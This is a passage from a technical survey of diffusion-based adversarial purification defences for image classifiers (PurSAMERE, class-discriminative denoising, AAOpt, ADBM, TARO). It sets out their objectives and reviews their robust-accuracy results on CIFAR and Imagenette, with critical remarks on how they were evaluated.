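Likelihood maximisation followed by an ordinary classifier had a robust accuracy of 71.68% under AutoAttack with BPDA gradients. This fell to 2.34% when the objective averaged over all noise levels. Averaging makes the purifier less random and so easier to attack, which suggests that much of the 71.68% came from randomness. The drop may instead come from including noise levels that do not help purification. Either way, minimising denoising error inside the correct box is not enough for robustness. Wesego and Rooshenas class both ScoreOpt and likelihood maximisation as test-time optimisation,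 and criticise such methods for typically using a single noise level per update.

### Flat minima without randomness

Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues (2026) removed the randomness on purpose in *PurSAMERE*, from February 2026. Their objective is ScoreOpt's denoising error divided by the noise variance:

R(x) = E‖D(x + σε) − x‖² / σ²

They also worked out what this expression favours when the noise is weak. By Tweedie's formula, D(x + σε) − x equals σε + σ² score(x + σε). Dividing by σ, expanding the score around x and averaging over ε gives

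R(x) ≈ d + σ²‖∇log p(x)‖² + 2σ² tr(∇²log p(x))

where d is the number of pixel values and tr(∇²log p) adds up the curvature of the log-density over all directions. The constant d has no effect on the search. The squared gradient is zero at every stationary point, including peaks, valleys and saddles. The curvature term separates them, because it is negative at a peak and positive at the bottom of a valley. Minimising R therefore draws x towards peaks of the density, while a purifier that only looks for a zero score may stop at a saddle. Under idealised assumptions about the network, Hoang and colleagues prove that the minimiser approaches a peak exponentially fast as σ goes to zero.

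A trained network only approximates the score, and its errors can create narrow false minima in R. PurSAMERE looks for a broad minimum by solving

min over x of [ max over ‖e‖ ≤ 1.5 of R(x + e) ]

with x no further than a chosen radius from x_adv. A narrow dip scores badly because R is high a short distance away. Sharpness-aware minimisation, the technique behind this formula, normally applies to a network's weights during training, but here it applies to the pixels.

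The algorithm passes through 232 noise levels, from 50 down to 0.01. At each level it moves x uphill on R by a distance of 1.5, computes the gradient there and uses it to step downhill from the original x. It then projects the result back into the allowed ball. Each gradient averages four noise images, so purifying one picture takes 1,856 forward and backward runs of the network.

The noise images come from fixed random seeds, so the same input always gives the same output. Hoang and colleagues give the attacker these seeds, so the attack doesn't need EOT. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy in per cent for three radii, under 20-step ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255. In the PGD column, the attacker knows only the classifier.

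| Radius | Clean | PGD on the classifier | BPDA with known seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91.18 | 87.88 | 48.17 |
| 2.5 | 88.45 | 86.73 | 63.35 |
| 3 | 85.68 | 84.17 | 69.08 |

At this budget δ is never longer than 1.74, so even the smallest ball contains the clean image. Larger balls still raise robust accuracy under BPDA by up to 21 points. Moving past the clean image towards a more typical one evidently helps the purifier, though it lowers clean accuracy somewhat. Other researchers had tested four diffusion purifiers with known seeds, and the best scored 39.16%.

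Part of that lead may come from the classifier, which Hoang and colleagues trained on purified images as well as ordinary ones. With 200 BPDA steps on 1,000 images, accuracy at radius 3 was 67.9% for ℓ∞, 66.9% for an ℓ1 budget of 12 (the sum of all changes) and 63.9% for an ℓ2 budget of 1. The average of 66.23% is well above the 53.5% listed for the best competing method, but the competing methods were tested against a different attack, BPDA with EOT, and their scores come from another paper.

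Fixing the seeds makes the result repeatable, but the attack still relies on inaccurate gradients. BPDA treats the purifier as the identity when computing gradients. This is a crude approximation because the purifier runs 232 rounds of optimisation, which can move an image further than the attacker did. An attack with better gradients could push accuracy below 69.08%.

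## Learning what adversarial perturbations look like

ScoreOpt, likelihood maximisation and PurSAMERE rely on diffusion models trained only on clean images, and they treat δ as an unspecified kind of damage. A defender who has the classifier can do better, because attacking it produces any number of attacked images paired with their clean originals. Researchers have used such pairs to train a denoiser, a data term and the reverse process of a diffusion model. Training on these pairs gives up part of purification's original appeal, which was that it required no knowledge of the attack.

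### A denoiser trained on attacked images

Gong, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Reverse Engineering of Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations*, call their task Reverse Engineering of Deceptions (RED), which shares only the acronym with regularization by denoising. A network D estimates x from x_adv in one pass, with no penalty and no optimisation on the input, and the denoising residual x_adv − D(x_adv) estimates δ. The purpose is partly forensic, since δ may reveal which wrong answer the attacker wanted and which parts of the picture the attack relied on.

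The obvious way to train D is to minimise the pixel error, E‖D(x_adv) − x‖₁, where the norm sums the absolute differences. This loss ignores the direction of the error, so D can under-denoise, removing most of δ but leaving enough in the classifier's most sensitive directions to fool it. Over-denoising removes image detail along with δ, which makes the estimate of δ inaccurate and can erase features that the classifier needs.

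In a CIFAR-10 test at 8/255, the perturbation δ had a length of at most 1.74. The denoiser trained only on pixel error produced images that were, on average, 0.94 from the clean ones, but the classifier gave only 9.90% of them the same label as the originals. Gong and colleagues also tested a denoiser trained as in denoised smoothing, with a loss that also rewards correct labels. Its images were 4.50 from the clean ones, further than the attacked images were, but the classifier gave 71.75% of them the right label.

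### Adding the classifier's answers to the loss

Gong and colleagues' own method, class-discriminative denoising, uses the classifier's answers twice. Let δ̂ = x_adv − D(x_adv) be the estimated perturbation, f a fixed classifier and CE the cross-entropy, a measure of how much two sets of class probabilities differ. The training loss is

E[‖D(x_adv) − x‖₁ + λ(CE(f(D(x_adv)), f(x)) + CE(f(x + δ̂), f(x_adv)))]

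The term with f(D(x_adv)) penalises a restored image that the classifier classifies differently from the clean one. The term with f(x + δ̂) adds the estimated perturbation to the clean image and penalises any failure to reproduce the attack. An estimate that is too weak will not fool the classifier, and one that contains stray image content may shift the prediction towards a class other than the one the attack produced.

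They trained a DnCNN on 37,500 attacked ImageNet photographs. The attacks were PGD, its one-step version FGSM, and CW, which searches for a small perturbation. They ran each attack on five classifiers, but f was always VGG19, an older standard network. During training they cropped and padded the images and pasted patches of one into another. They applied the cross-entropy terms only where these changes did not alter the classifier's predictions.

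The table compares this method with the same network trained on pixel error alone. Clean agreement is the share of restored images that get the same label as the clean original. Attack agreement is the share of cases in which x + δ̂ gets the same wrong label as x_adv.

| Attack | Clean agreement, pixel error only | Clean agreement, full loss | Attack agreement, pixel error only | Attack agreement, full loss |
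|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same kinds as in training | 42.80% | 85.71% | 71.97% | 80.43% |
| AutoAttack | 84.69% | 94.58% | 85.53% | 88.39% |
| Feature attack | 82.90% | 93.25% | 26.97% | 63.48% |
| Wasserstein attack | 92.50% | 97.50% | 35.00% | 37.50% |
| PGD on a smoothed classifier | 68.13% | 76.10% | 58.24% | 61.54% |
| PGD on denoiser and classifier | 33.20% | 36.29% | 51.21% | 57.11% |

On the familiar attacks, the full loss doubled clean agreement while the average pixel error rose from 9.32 to 13.04. The denoised smoothing loss reached a similar clean agreement, 86.64%, but its pixel error was 19.19 and its attack agreement was only 72.47%. Most of the improvement came from the cross-entropy terms, since clean agreement was 47.61% with λ = 0 and the same cropping and pasting. Doubling λ from its usual 0.025 increased the pixel error further without improving agreement.

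A correct label does not prove that a method has recovered the image. Gong and colleagues also ran PGD in reverse, pushing attacked images towards the true class, which they supplied. In one setting this restored 99.8% of the labels, but it did so by adding a second perturbation on top of the first. The resulting images were on average farther from the clean images than the attacked ones were (27.53 compared with 20.60), and the implied perturbation reproduced the attack only 4.8% of the time.

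### How the denoiser handles unfamiliar attacks

Most of the table's rows are attacks that were not used to train the denoiser. The feature attack makes the classifier's internal features resemble those of a different picture. The Wasserstein attack limits how far brightness may move between pixels instead of how much each pixel may change. Clean agreement was above 93% on both of these and on AutoAttack, higher than on the attacks used in training. Gong and colleagues take this as evidence that the method generalises. However, the denoiser trained on pixel error alone improved even more, from 42.80% to between 82% and 93%, so these images were probably easier to restore.

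In Gong and colleagues' results, attack agreement falls to 37.50% for the Wasserstein attack. They describe this attack as harder because clean agreement is lower, but their own figures show the reverse. Purification needs only clean agreement, so this attack was the easiest of the six to purify, and it is hard only when the goal is to reconstruct the perturbation.

Another test used equal numbers of attacked images, clean images and images with random noise. Denoising raised accuracy from 63.08% to 89.11%, although D was not trained on clean or randomly noised images. This matters because there is usually no way to know which of a purifier's inputs an attacker has altered.

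In the last row of the table, where PGD targeted the denoiser and the classifier together, clean agreement fell to 36.29%. Part of the drop may come from the large budget of 20/255. But all the training attacks had targeted classifiers without a denoiser, so D had no examples of perturbations designed to remain effective after denoising.

### AAOpt: a learned data term

Wesego and Rooshenas (2025), in *Adversary Aware Optimization for Robust Defense*, keep the MAP objective and learn only the part that describes the damage. Their method, AAOpt, searches for the image x that minimises

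−log p(x) − λ log p_pert(x − x_adv)

Here p is a diffusion model of clean images and p_pert is a second diffusion model, trained on perturbations from generated attacks. The residual x − x_adv is −δ when x is the true clean image. If p_pert were a Gaussian centred on zero, the second term would become the usual squared distance, so AAOpt generalises the ScoreOpt objective that had given disappointing results.

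A learned model of the perturbations can push the estimate towards a plausible clean value, while the Gaussian term only pulls it back towards x_adv. Suppose that attacks always change a pixel value by exactly a, up or down with equal probability, and that the current estimate differs from x_adv by 0.1a. At a noise level of a/2, an ideal denoiser for these perturbations maps 0.1a to about 0.38a, so the learned term pushes the estimate further from x_adv. At a noise level of 2a, the denoiser maps 0.1a to only 0.025a, so the learned term pulls the estimate back, as the Gaussian term does. The benefit therefore depends on using p_pert at noise levels that are small compared with the perturbation.

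The learned model receives only the residual, so it can represent the size and texture of typical perturbations but not how δ depends on the image. For example, p_pert assigns a perturbation made for a picture of a dog the same probability when it appears on a picture of a lorry.

### One AAOpt update

The TARO paper, in which Wesego and Rooshenas extend AAOpt to several noise levels, sets out the procedure in full. With a single noise level, each update works as follows, starting from x = x_adv:

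1. Draw a time t and Gaussian noise ε, and form the noisy image x_t = x + σ_t ε.
2. Denoise x_t and compute the predicted noise, ε̂ = (x_t − D(x_t))/σ_t.
3. Compute the residual r = x − x_adv, draw fresh noise ε′, and form r_t = √α_t r + √(1 − α_t) ε′, where α_t sets how much of the residual remains.
4. Run the perturbation model on r_t to predict its noise, ε̂′.
5. Move x a short way against (ε̂ − ε) + λ(ε̂′ − ε′).

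AAOpt is in effect RED-diff with the squared distance replaced by a second diffusion model. Each update runs each network forward once and, unlike a ScoreOpt update, does not compute a Jacobian.

### Results for AAOpt

The abstract of the AAOpt paper reports "strong robust accuracy" on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 against a range of common attacks. The figures below come from the TARO paper, for which Wesego and Rooshenas reran AAOpt. The attacks have a budget of 8/255 in ℓ∞ or 0.5 in ℓ2. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet. All values are percentages.

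| Data and attack | ScoreOpt-O, robust | ScoreOpt-N, robust | AAOpt, clean | AAOpt, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD+EOT, ℓ∞ | 64.96 | 65.62 | 91.53 | 85.12 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD+EOT, ℓ2 | 79.09 | 84.86 | 91.48 | 86.40 |
| CIFAR-10, BPDA+EOT, ℓ∞ | 81.36 | 90.07 | 92.10 | 91.36 |
| CIFAR-100, BPDA+EOT, ℓ∞ | 66.11 | 60.21 | 69.68 | 66.20 |
| Imagenette, PGD+EOT, ℓ∞ | 69.5 | – | 80.4 | 66.4 |

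AAOpt has a large advantage, almost 20 points, only in the first row. In the others it leads the better version of ScoreOpt by less than two points, except on Imagenette, where it trails by three. The PGD attack on CIFAR-10 also approximated the purifier's gradient with a single step, so it may have missed perturbations that a more exact attack would find. The rerun used 20 random samples in both the defence and the attack, whereas the original evaluation used more in the defence.

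These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the perturbation model, because AAOpt and ScoreOpt also compute their gradients differently. Adding the perturbation model to TARO is a cleaner test, and it suggests that the model is useful only in some settings. Robust accuracy rose from 69.21% to 88.19% under ℓ2 attacks but fell slightly under ℓ∞ attacks, from 88.27% to 86.91%.

Although AAOpt was trained on attacks, it also helped with most ordinary corruption. Across five kinds, including random noise, snow and JPEG compression, the classifier averaged 87.1% accuracy with AAOpt, compared with 83.3% with ScoreOpt-O and 76.3% without a purifier. The classifier did better without AAOpt only on brightness changes.

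### ADBM: training the reverse process on attacks

DiffPure's reverse process was trained only on noised clean images, but it is applied to noised attacked images, which still contain some of δ. *ADBM* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024) instead trains the reverse process to start from a noised attacked image and end at the clean one.

A network could in principle learn to map x_adv to x without any added noise. Li and colleagues explain that this tends to fail for the related family of diffusion bridge models because the attacked image is so close to the clean one that a network can achieve a very small loss by copying its input. Copying no longer gives such a small loss when noise is added first.

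Let T be the time at which purification starts. In the notation used for diffusion models above, ADBM trains on images of the form

x_t = a_t x + s_t ε + c_t δ, with c_t = a_T² s_t² / (a_t s_T²)

At t = T, c_t equals a_T, so x_T is the attacked image with noise added. At t = 0, c_t is zero and only the clean image remains. In between, the remaining share of δ shrinks roughly in proportion to the variance of the remaining noise. Li and colleagues derived this schedule by requiring δ to cancel out of the formula for a reverse step, since a purifier receives x_adv and cannot separate δ from it. ADBM can therefore use standard samplers without modification.

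The network learns to predict ε + (c_t/s_t)δ, whereas an ordinary diffusion model predicts ε alone. It treats what is left of the perturbation as part of the noise. Because the two targets are similar, training can start from an existing diffusion model and needs only 30,000 more steps, about a tenth of the original training.

The training perturbations come from an attack on the purifier and classifier together. For each batch, Li and colleagues draw t and ε and hold them fixed. They denoise the image in one step, pass it to a frozen classifier and use three PGD steps to find a δ within 8/255 that raises the classifier's loss. Because the noise is fixed, they don't need the averaging that an attack on a random defence normally requires.

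They also prove that one-step purification recovers the clean image perfectly if the training loss goes to zero. That condition cannot be met on natural images, because even an ideal denoiser returns an average of possible clean images.

### Attacks that ADBM had not seen

Li and colleagues trained ADBM only on ℓ∞ perturbations, then tested it on ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks too, with budgets of 12 and 1 respectively. They attacked the purifiers with 200 steps of PGD, computing the gradient through the whole purification process and averaging it over 20 runs at each step. They used AutoAttack on adversarially trained networks, which are not random. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in per cent. The last row shows the adversarially trained network with the highest ℓ∞ accuracy in their comparison, which was also trained only on ℓ∞ attacks.

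| Method | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 92.5 | 42.2 | 44.3 | 60.8 |
| ADBM | 91.9 | 47.7 | 49.6 | 63.3 |
| Adversarial training | 93.25 | 70.72 | 8.48 | 28.98 |

ADBM improves on DiffPure by 5.5 points on the ℓ∞ attack it was trained on and by 5.3 points on the unseen ℓ1 attack. Its 2.5-point gain on ℓ2 is close to the reported spread of about two points between runs. Training on one kind of attack did not make the purifier worse on the others. But DiffPure, which was trained without any attacks, also far outperforms adversarial training on ℓ1 and ℓ2, so most of ADBM's robustness across attack types comes from the diffusion model, and the extra training adds a modest amount.

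The gain also depends heavily on how the training attacks are made. ADBM averages 53.5% over the three norms, compared with 49.1% for DiffPure. The ADBM average fell to 50.1% when Li and colleagues generated perturbations without the classifier, by raising the diffusion model's loss. In a separate test, redrawing either the time or the noise during the attack lowered it from 53.5% to 50.2%. Training on perturbations that do not defeat the purifier and classifier together helps very little, which fits the poor result of Gong and colleagues' denoiser against attacks that took it into account.

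A purifier trained with one classifier can also protect others. Li and colleagues trained ADBM with one network and used it in front of a smaller one and a vision transformer, which has a quite different design. Robust accuracy was comparable to that of purifiers trained for those classifiers. Gong and colleagues had found that a denoiser guided by VGG19 worked on attacks against other networks. Dependence on the attack seems to be a more serious limitation than dependence on the classifier.

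The additional training makes little difference against attackers who can only query the system or transfer perturbations from another model. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, ADBM's accuracy averaged 93.21% over four such attacks and DiffPure's averaged 92.20%, both close to their accuracy on clean images.

*Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2024) calls retraining or fine-tuning a diffusion model on attacks "computationally prohibitive" and instead adds guidance to the existing model's reverse process. ADBM's fine-tuning takes less compute than this suggests, at least for small images. Its purifier also remains fast, with an average robust accuracy of 52.8% after a single reverse step, compared with 53.5% after five. However, Li and colleagues lacked the resources to run experiments on the full ImageNet dataset and used a subset of 100 classes.

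Results for ADDT, another method that fine-tunes diffusion models on adversarial perturbations, are more uneven. Hoang and colleagues quote figures for BPDA with known random seeds, where ADDT raised a purifier's robust accuracy from 4.98% to 39.16% with a deterministic sampler but only from 16.8% to 17.09% with a random sampler. ADBM has since lost its lead on SVHN, where *AMRM-Pure* (2026) reports 55.90% against ℓ∞ attacks and 70.18% against ℓ2, compared with 47.90% and 65.70% for ADBM.

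AAOpt's 85.12% and ADBM's 47.7% were measured under very different ℓ∞ attacks, so they don't show that a learned data term works better than a retrained reverse process. Wesego and Rooshenas list ADBM at 70.51% under BPDA+EOT, well below ScoreOpt-N at 90.07%, but Li and colleagues measured 13.28% for ScoreOpt under the longer attack with full gradients.

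## Combining several noise levels in one recovery step

ScoreOpt and AAOpt denoise the image at one noise level per update. TARO (Temporal Adversarial Rectification Optimization), which Wesego and Rooshenas published in May 2026, denoises it at two or three levels per update and combines the results. "Temporal" refers to the noise levels, which diffusion models index by time. TARO needs no training on attacks because it uses an ordinary diffusion model of clean images.

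### Coarse and fine denoising

Every purifier that adds noise needs a noise level that weakens the perturbation without erasing the content that determines the label. ScoreOpt uses only low levels.

Other methods vary the noise level between images or within a single image. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) starts from a preset level and adjusts it for each image using the diffusion model's score. The adjustment can only lower the level, so some perturbations may survive. *Divide and Conquer* (2025) adds strong noise only to the pixels that the classifier focuses on, and weak noise to the rest. This spares the background, but the strong noise probably falls on the object itself.

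TARO applies both levels to the whole image. With a low noise level σ_f and a higher one σ_c, it computes a fine and a coarse estimate:

u_f = D(x + σ_f ε_f)

u_c = D(x + σ_c ε_c)

The premise is that u_c retains less of the perturbation than u_f, but also less of the detail that the classifier needs. In the two-level version, TARO-2, σ_c is the square root of 2σ_f. In the main CIFAR-10 tests, σ_f falls from 0.25 to 0 during a run, so σ_c starts at about 0.71.

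### A product of smoothed densities

Let p_σ be the density of natural images after adding noise of level σ. A low σ preserves most of the structure of the original density, and a high σ smooths it heavily. To combine several levels into one prior, raise each density to a power and multiply:

p(x) ∝ p_σ₁(x)^w₁ · p_σ₂(x)^w₂ · …

If all the exponents are positive, an image is probable under this prior only if it is plausible at every level. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the score of the combined prior is a weighted sum of the separate scores. Tweedie's formula then replaces each score with a denoiser:

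∇log p(x) = Σ w_k ∇log p_σₖ(x) = Σ (w_k / σ_k²)(D_k(x) − x)

Choosing w_k = a_k σ_k², where the a_k add up to 1, simplifies this to

∇log p(x) = Σ a_k D_k(x) − x

A gradient ascent step on the combined prior therefore moves x towards a weighted average of the denoised images. This step is the RED update with an averaged denoiser in place of D.

With positive weights, the average lies between the coarse and fine estimates, so it is blurrier than the fine one. Mardani and colleagues lost fine texture this way when they used 25 noise levels at once. TARO avoids the problem by allowing negative weights.

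### Extrapolating past the fine estimate

The two-level target is

u_γ = u_c + γ(u_f − u_c)

The difference u_f − u_c is the detail that appears when the noise is reduced, and γ sets how much of it to add to the coarse estimate u_c. Suppose one pixel has u_c = 0.40 and u_f = 0.50. With γ = 0.5, the target is 0.45, halfway between the two. With γ = 1, it is 0.50, equal to the fine estimate u_f. With γ = 1.5, it is 0.40 + 1.5 × 0.10 = 0.55, which is beyond the fine estimate. TARO-2 usually uses γ = 1.4, which weights the fine estimate by 1.4 and the coarse one by −0.4.

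TARO-3 adds a middle level and raises γ to a power for the finest difference:

u = u_c + γ(u_m − u_c) + γ²(u_f − u_m)

Its setting of γ = 1.1 gives weights of 1.21 on the fine estimate, −0.11 on the middle one and −0.10 on the coarse one.

Image generators use the same kind of extrapolation, called guidance. *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself* (2024) extrapolates from a weak denoiser through a stronger one. *Self-Guidance* (2024) needs only one model, which it runs a second time with a slightly higher noise-level setting.

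Wesego and Rooshenas explain the effect of γ > 1 by treating both smoothed densities, the fine p_f and the coarse p_c, as locally Gaussian. The combined density is proportional to p_f^γ / p_c^(γ−1), so its precision (the inverse of the variance) is γ times the fine precision minus (γ − 1) times the coarse precision. If the fine density has variance 1 and the coarse one variance 2, then γ = 1.5 gives a precision of 1.5 − 0.25 = 1.25 and a variance of 0.8. The combined density is narrower than either of the two, so it favours sharper images.

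However, the algorithm applies γ to the denoisers, and converting between denoisers and densities involves a factor of σ². At noise levels of 0.25 and 0.71, σ_c² is eight times σ_f². With γ = 1.5, the negative exponent on the coarse density is therefore 2.7 times as large in magnitude as the positive exponent on the fine density, and the product of the two may have no peak.

When a pattern's strength is normally distributed across natural images with variance v, the ideal denoiser keeps a fraction v/(v + σ²) of that pattern. The table shows how much of each pattern the target contains, relative to the amount in the current image.

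| Variance of the pattern | Coarse, σ = 0.71 | Fine, σ = 0.25 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (broad layout) | 95% | 99% | 97% | 101% | 108% |
| 0.5 (medium detail) | 50% | 89% | 69% | 108% | 167% |
| 0.01 (faint texture) | 2% | 14% | 8% | 20% | 37% |

Above 100%, each update strengthens the pattern instead of weakening it. At γ = 1.5 the effect is mild, and twenty small steps limit the growth. At γ = 3, medium detail and any part of δ that resembles it grow quickly.

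### The fixed-target update

Once TARO has computed u_γ, it treats the target as a constant and takes a step on

½‖x − stop[u_γ]‖²

The gradient is x − u_γ, so each update runs the denoiser once per noise level and needs no Jacobian. If the example pixel is currently 0.60, the gradient is 0.60 − 0.55 = 0.05, and plain gradient descent with a step size of 0.2 moves the pixel to 0.59. The next update recomputes the target from the new image.

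A complete run of TARO-2 on CIFAR-10 has these steps:

1. Set x to x_adv.
2. Take the next fine level from a descending schedule and compute the coarse level from it.
3. Add separately drawn noise at each level and denoise both copies.
4. Combine the results into u_γ and hold it fixed.
5. Move x towards u_γ with an optimiser whose step size is 0.02.
6. Return to line 2 until 20 updates are complete, then output x.

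Wesego and Rooshenas formulate purification with a data term, but the settings they list for TARO include no weight for that term, and they describe TARO's prior as unconstrained. The attacked image apparently enters only as the starting point, as in the simplest version of ScoreOpt. If so, the method has to rely on the small number of updates to keep x close to the original picture.

### Bias, variance and the consistency penalty

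Proposition 1 of the TARO paper splits the error of the target into two parts. Let x* be the clean image, and write each estimate as x* plus an average error b and a random error ξ with mean zero:

u_c = x* + b_c + ξ_c

u_f = x* + b_f + ξ_f

Substituting these into the formula for u_γ and averaging over the random errors gives

E‖u_γ − x*‖² = ‖b_c + γ(b_f − b_c)‖² + E‖ξ_c + γ(ξ_f − ξ_c)‖²

The first part is the squared bias and the second is the variance. Extrapolation can cancel the bias if both estimates are biased in the same direction and the coarse one is more biased. Suppose the clean pixel value is 0.55, the coarse estimate averages 0.40 and the other averages 0.50. Their biases are −0.15 and −0.05, and γ = 1.5 removes the bias.

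Raising γ above 1 also increases the variance. If the random errors are independent, with standard deviations of 0.02 for the coarse estimate and 0.04 for the fine one, the expected squared error is 0.0041 at γ = 1 and 0.0037 at γ = 1.5. At γ = 2 it rises to 0.0093, because the target overshoots and also amplifies the random errors.

The proposition is an identity that holds for every γ, so it does not prove that extrapolation helps. Under an attack, extrapolation can also increase the error. If the clean value were 0.45 and the perturbation had raised the fine estimate to 0.50, the fine estimate would be wrong by 0.05 and the target of 0.55 would be wrong by 0.10. By TARO's premise, the fine estimate contains more of δ than the coarse one, so part of the difference that γ amplifies is the perturbation.

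Wesego and Rooshenas therefore tested an additional penalty on disagreement between the denoised images, which they call consistency regularisation. It favours images for which u_f and u_c are close, so γ has a smaller difference to amplify. For linear denoisers, this penalty mainly weakens patterns that fine denoising keeps and coarse denoising removes, whether they belong to the picture or to the attack. The disagreement depends on the image only through the denoisers, so computing the penalty's gradient directly would again require the Jacobian that the fixed target avoids.

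### Accuracy at different values of γ

The main ablation used TARO-2 on CIFAR-10 with the WRN-28-10 classifier, under 20-step PGD+EOT attacks at the usual ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets. All values are percentages.

| γ | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | Clean, with penalty | ℓ∞, with penalty | ℓ2, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 82.28 | 73.56 | 57.48 | 81.83 | 73.82 | 75.51 |
| 0.75 | 85.73 | 79.55 | 61.00 | 84.50 | 78.51 | 79.42 |
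| 1.0 | 91.46 | 85.93 | 63.40 | 89.71 | 84.43 | 85.28 |
| 1.5 | 93.09 | 87.04 | 69.33 | 92.77 | 87.82 | 89.05 |
| 2.0 | 92.96 | 79.68 | 72.91 | 92.83 | 80.90 | 86.39 |
| 3.0 | 91.46 | 55.79 | 66.27 | 91.40 | 58.13 | 74.86 |

When γ is below 1, the target stays close to the coarse estimate, and both clean and robust accuracy are lower. Under ℓ∞ attacks, robust accuracy peaks at γ = 1.5 and then falls steeply. At γ = 3, the classifier still labels 91.46% of clean images correctly but only 55.79% of attacked ones. This fits the linear calculation, in which a large γ strengthens medium detail along with any perturbation that resembles it.

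In the row for γ = 1, TARO without the penalty uses a single noise level and already reaches 85.93% under ℓ∞ attacks. Extrapolating to γ = 1.5 adds 1.1 points, which is less than the reported spread of 1.8 points between trials. So most of TARO's ℓ∞ robustness in this test does not come from combining noise levels.

Under ℓ2 attacks, the second noise level matters much more. At γ = 1.5, the penalty raises robust accuracy from 69.33% to 89.05%, and at γ = 1 it adds almost 22 points even though the target contains no coarse estimate. The benefit seems to come mainly from requiring the two levels to agree, since extrapolation without the penalty adds at most 9.5 points over γ = 1.

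TARO without the penalty does worse under ℓ2 than under ℓ∞, which is odd because the ℓ2 budget allows much shorter perturbations. DiffPure, ScoreOpt and AAOpt all do better under ℓ2. The ℓ∞ attack on TARO may have missed damaging perturbations. A test with fuller gradients supports this explanation: TARO-2 kept only 71.09% accuracy.

The results for γ < 1 also help explain why extrapolation works. *Guidance as Variance Matching* (2026) contrasts two explanations for image generators. The first is that a weak model makes the same errors as a strong one, only larger, so extrapolating cancels them. The second, which the paper proposes, is based on the random scatter that training leaves in each model's predictions, and it implies that guidance can also work with a negative scale. In TARO, a negative scale corresponds to γ < 1, which lowered every accuracy in the table. The first explanation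 therefore fits TARO better, probably because the coarse estimate is consistently blurrier and not just more scattered.

### Comparison with ScoreOpt and AAOpt

In the main ℓ∞ comparison on CIFAR-10, TARO-2 reached 88.27% robust accuracy, compared with 64.96% for ScoreOpt-O and 85.12% for AAOpt. Its clean accuracy was 93.41%, close to the undefended classifier's 94.78%. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent for this and other tests. The last two columns show hybrids that add AAOpt's perturbation model, and the ScoreOpt column shows the better of its two versions where both have results.

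| Data and attack | ScoreOpt | AAOpt | TARO-2 | TARO-3 | TARO-2 hybrid | TARO-3 hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD+EOT, ℓ∞ | 65.62 | 85.12 | 88.27 | 88.57 | 86.91 | 87.46 |
| The same, WRN-70-16 | 70.20 | 85.05 | 88.56 | 88.37 | 86.91 | 87.59 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD+EOT, ℓ2 | 84.86 | 86.40 | 69.21 | 68.86 | 88.19 | 88.39 |
| CIFAR-10, BPDA+EOT, ℓ∞ | 90.07 | 91.36 | 88.90 | 86.87 | 92.49 | 93.04 |
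| CIFAR-100, BPDA+EOT, ℓ∞ | 66.11 | 66.20 | 66.71 | 68.66 | 70.65 | 72.41 |
| Imagenette, PGD+EOT, ℓ∞ | 69.5 | 66.4 | 72.3 | – | 67.3 | – |

All the PGD attacks in the main CIFAR-10 comparison approximated the gradient of the whole purification with a single step, so they may have missed perturbations that survive TARO's twenty updates. Zhang and colleagues compared this kind of approximation with the exact gradient on ScoreOpt and found almost identical attack success, 50.98% under ℓ∞ in both cases. But they ran ScoreOpt for only one optimisation step, so their result is weak evidence for how the approximation performs over twenty.

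The approximation also makes it hard to compare TARO with adversarial training. The best adversarially trained WRN-70-16 in the same comparison has 72.46% robust accuracy, 16 points below TARO-2, but attacks on it can use its exact gradient.

Some of the gap between TARO and ScoreOpt may come from averaging over random samples in the defence. TARO used 20 samples in both the defence and the attack. Wesego and Rooshenas used the same number for the baselines they reimplemented, but AAOpt is the only baseline they name as reimplemented for direct comparison. If ScoreOpt used fewer samples, it would be at a disadvantage.

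Under BPDA on CIFAR-10, TARO on its own does worse than ScoreOpt-N and AAOpt, and the three-level version does worse than the two-level one. This conflicts with the paper's interpretation of the BPDA results as showing that several levels give a stronger signal than one. TARO has a small lead on CIFAR-100, where it ran for only three updates, but the spread between trials was about two points.

On Imagenette, TARO-2 had the highest robust accuracy, but its lead of 2.8 points is again close to the spread. Its clean accuracy was 81.6%, compared with 82.9% for the undefended classifier and 76.4% for ScoreOpt-O.

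The choice of coarse level seems to matter little. With σ_c equal to twice σ_f instead of the square root of 2σ_f, TARO-2 reached 89.05% under the ℓ∞ PGD attack. The starting level is less settled. Wesego and Rooshenas started the fine level at 0.25 against PGD but at 0.5 against BPDA on CIFAR-10, so TARO's scores, like ScoreOpt's, come from settings matched to the attack.

### Adding the perturbation model

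The hybrid keeps AAOpt's perturbation model and replaces its single-level prior. At each update it denoises the image at every level, combines the noisy copies and the denoised images with the same weights, and derives one predicted noise from the two results. On average, the prior's contribution to the gradient is

(x − u_γ) / σ_t

where σ_t is the noise level at the base time t. This is TARO's pull towards the target, made stronger at low noise. The perturbation model then adds its own gradient with a weight of 0.25 on CIFAR-10 and 0.4 on CIFAR-100.

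The hybrid and AAOpt both use the perturbation model, so comparing them shows fairly directly how much the additional noise levels help. The hybrids' robust accuracy is 1.1 to 2.5 points higher than AAOpt's on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, the gain is 4.5 points with two levels and 6.2 with three, and on Imagenette it is 0.9 with two. These gains are useful but far smaller than TARO's lead over ScoreOpt under the ℓ∞ PGD attack.

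The comparison between the hybrid and TARO alone does not isolate the effect of the perturbation model. In the PGD tests, the two-level hybrid also used γ = 1.1 instead of 1.4, a step size five times as large, and randomly drawn noise levels instead of a descending schedule. Any of these changes could have contributed to its recovery under ℓ2 attacks. TARO-2 with the consistency penalty also did well under these attacks without the perturbation model, reaching 88.99%, slightly above both hybrids. TARO-3 with the penalty reached 86.97%.

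The hybrid's highest score under attack, 93.04% against BPDA, is about half a point below its clean accuracy of 93.59%. Either the purification was nearly perfect or the gradients were nearly useless for the attack. The second explanation is plausible because BPDA treats the purifier as the identity when computing gradients.

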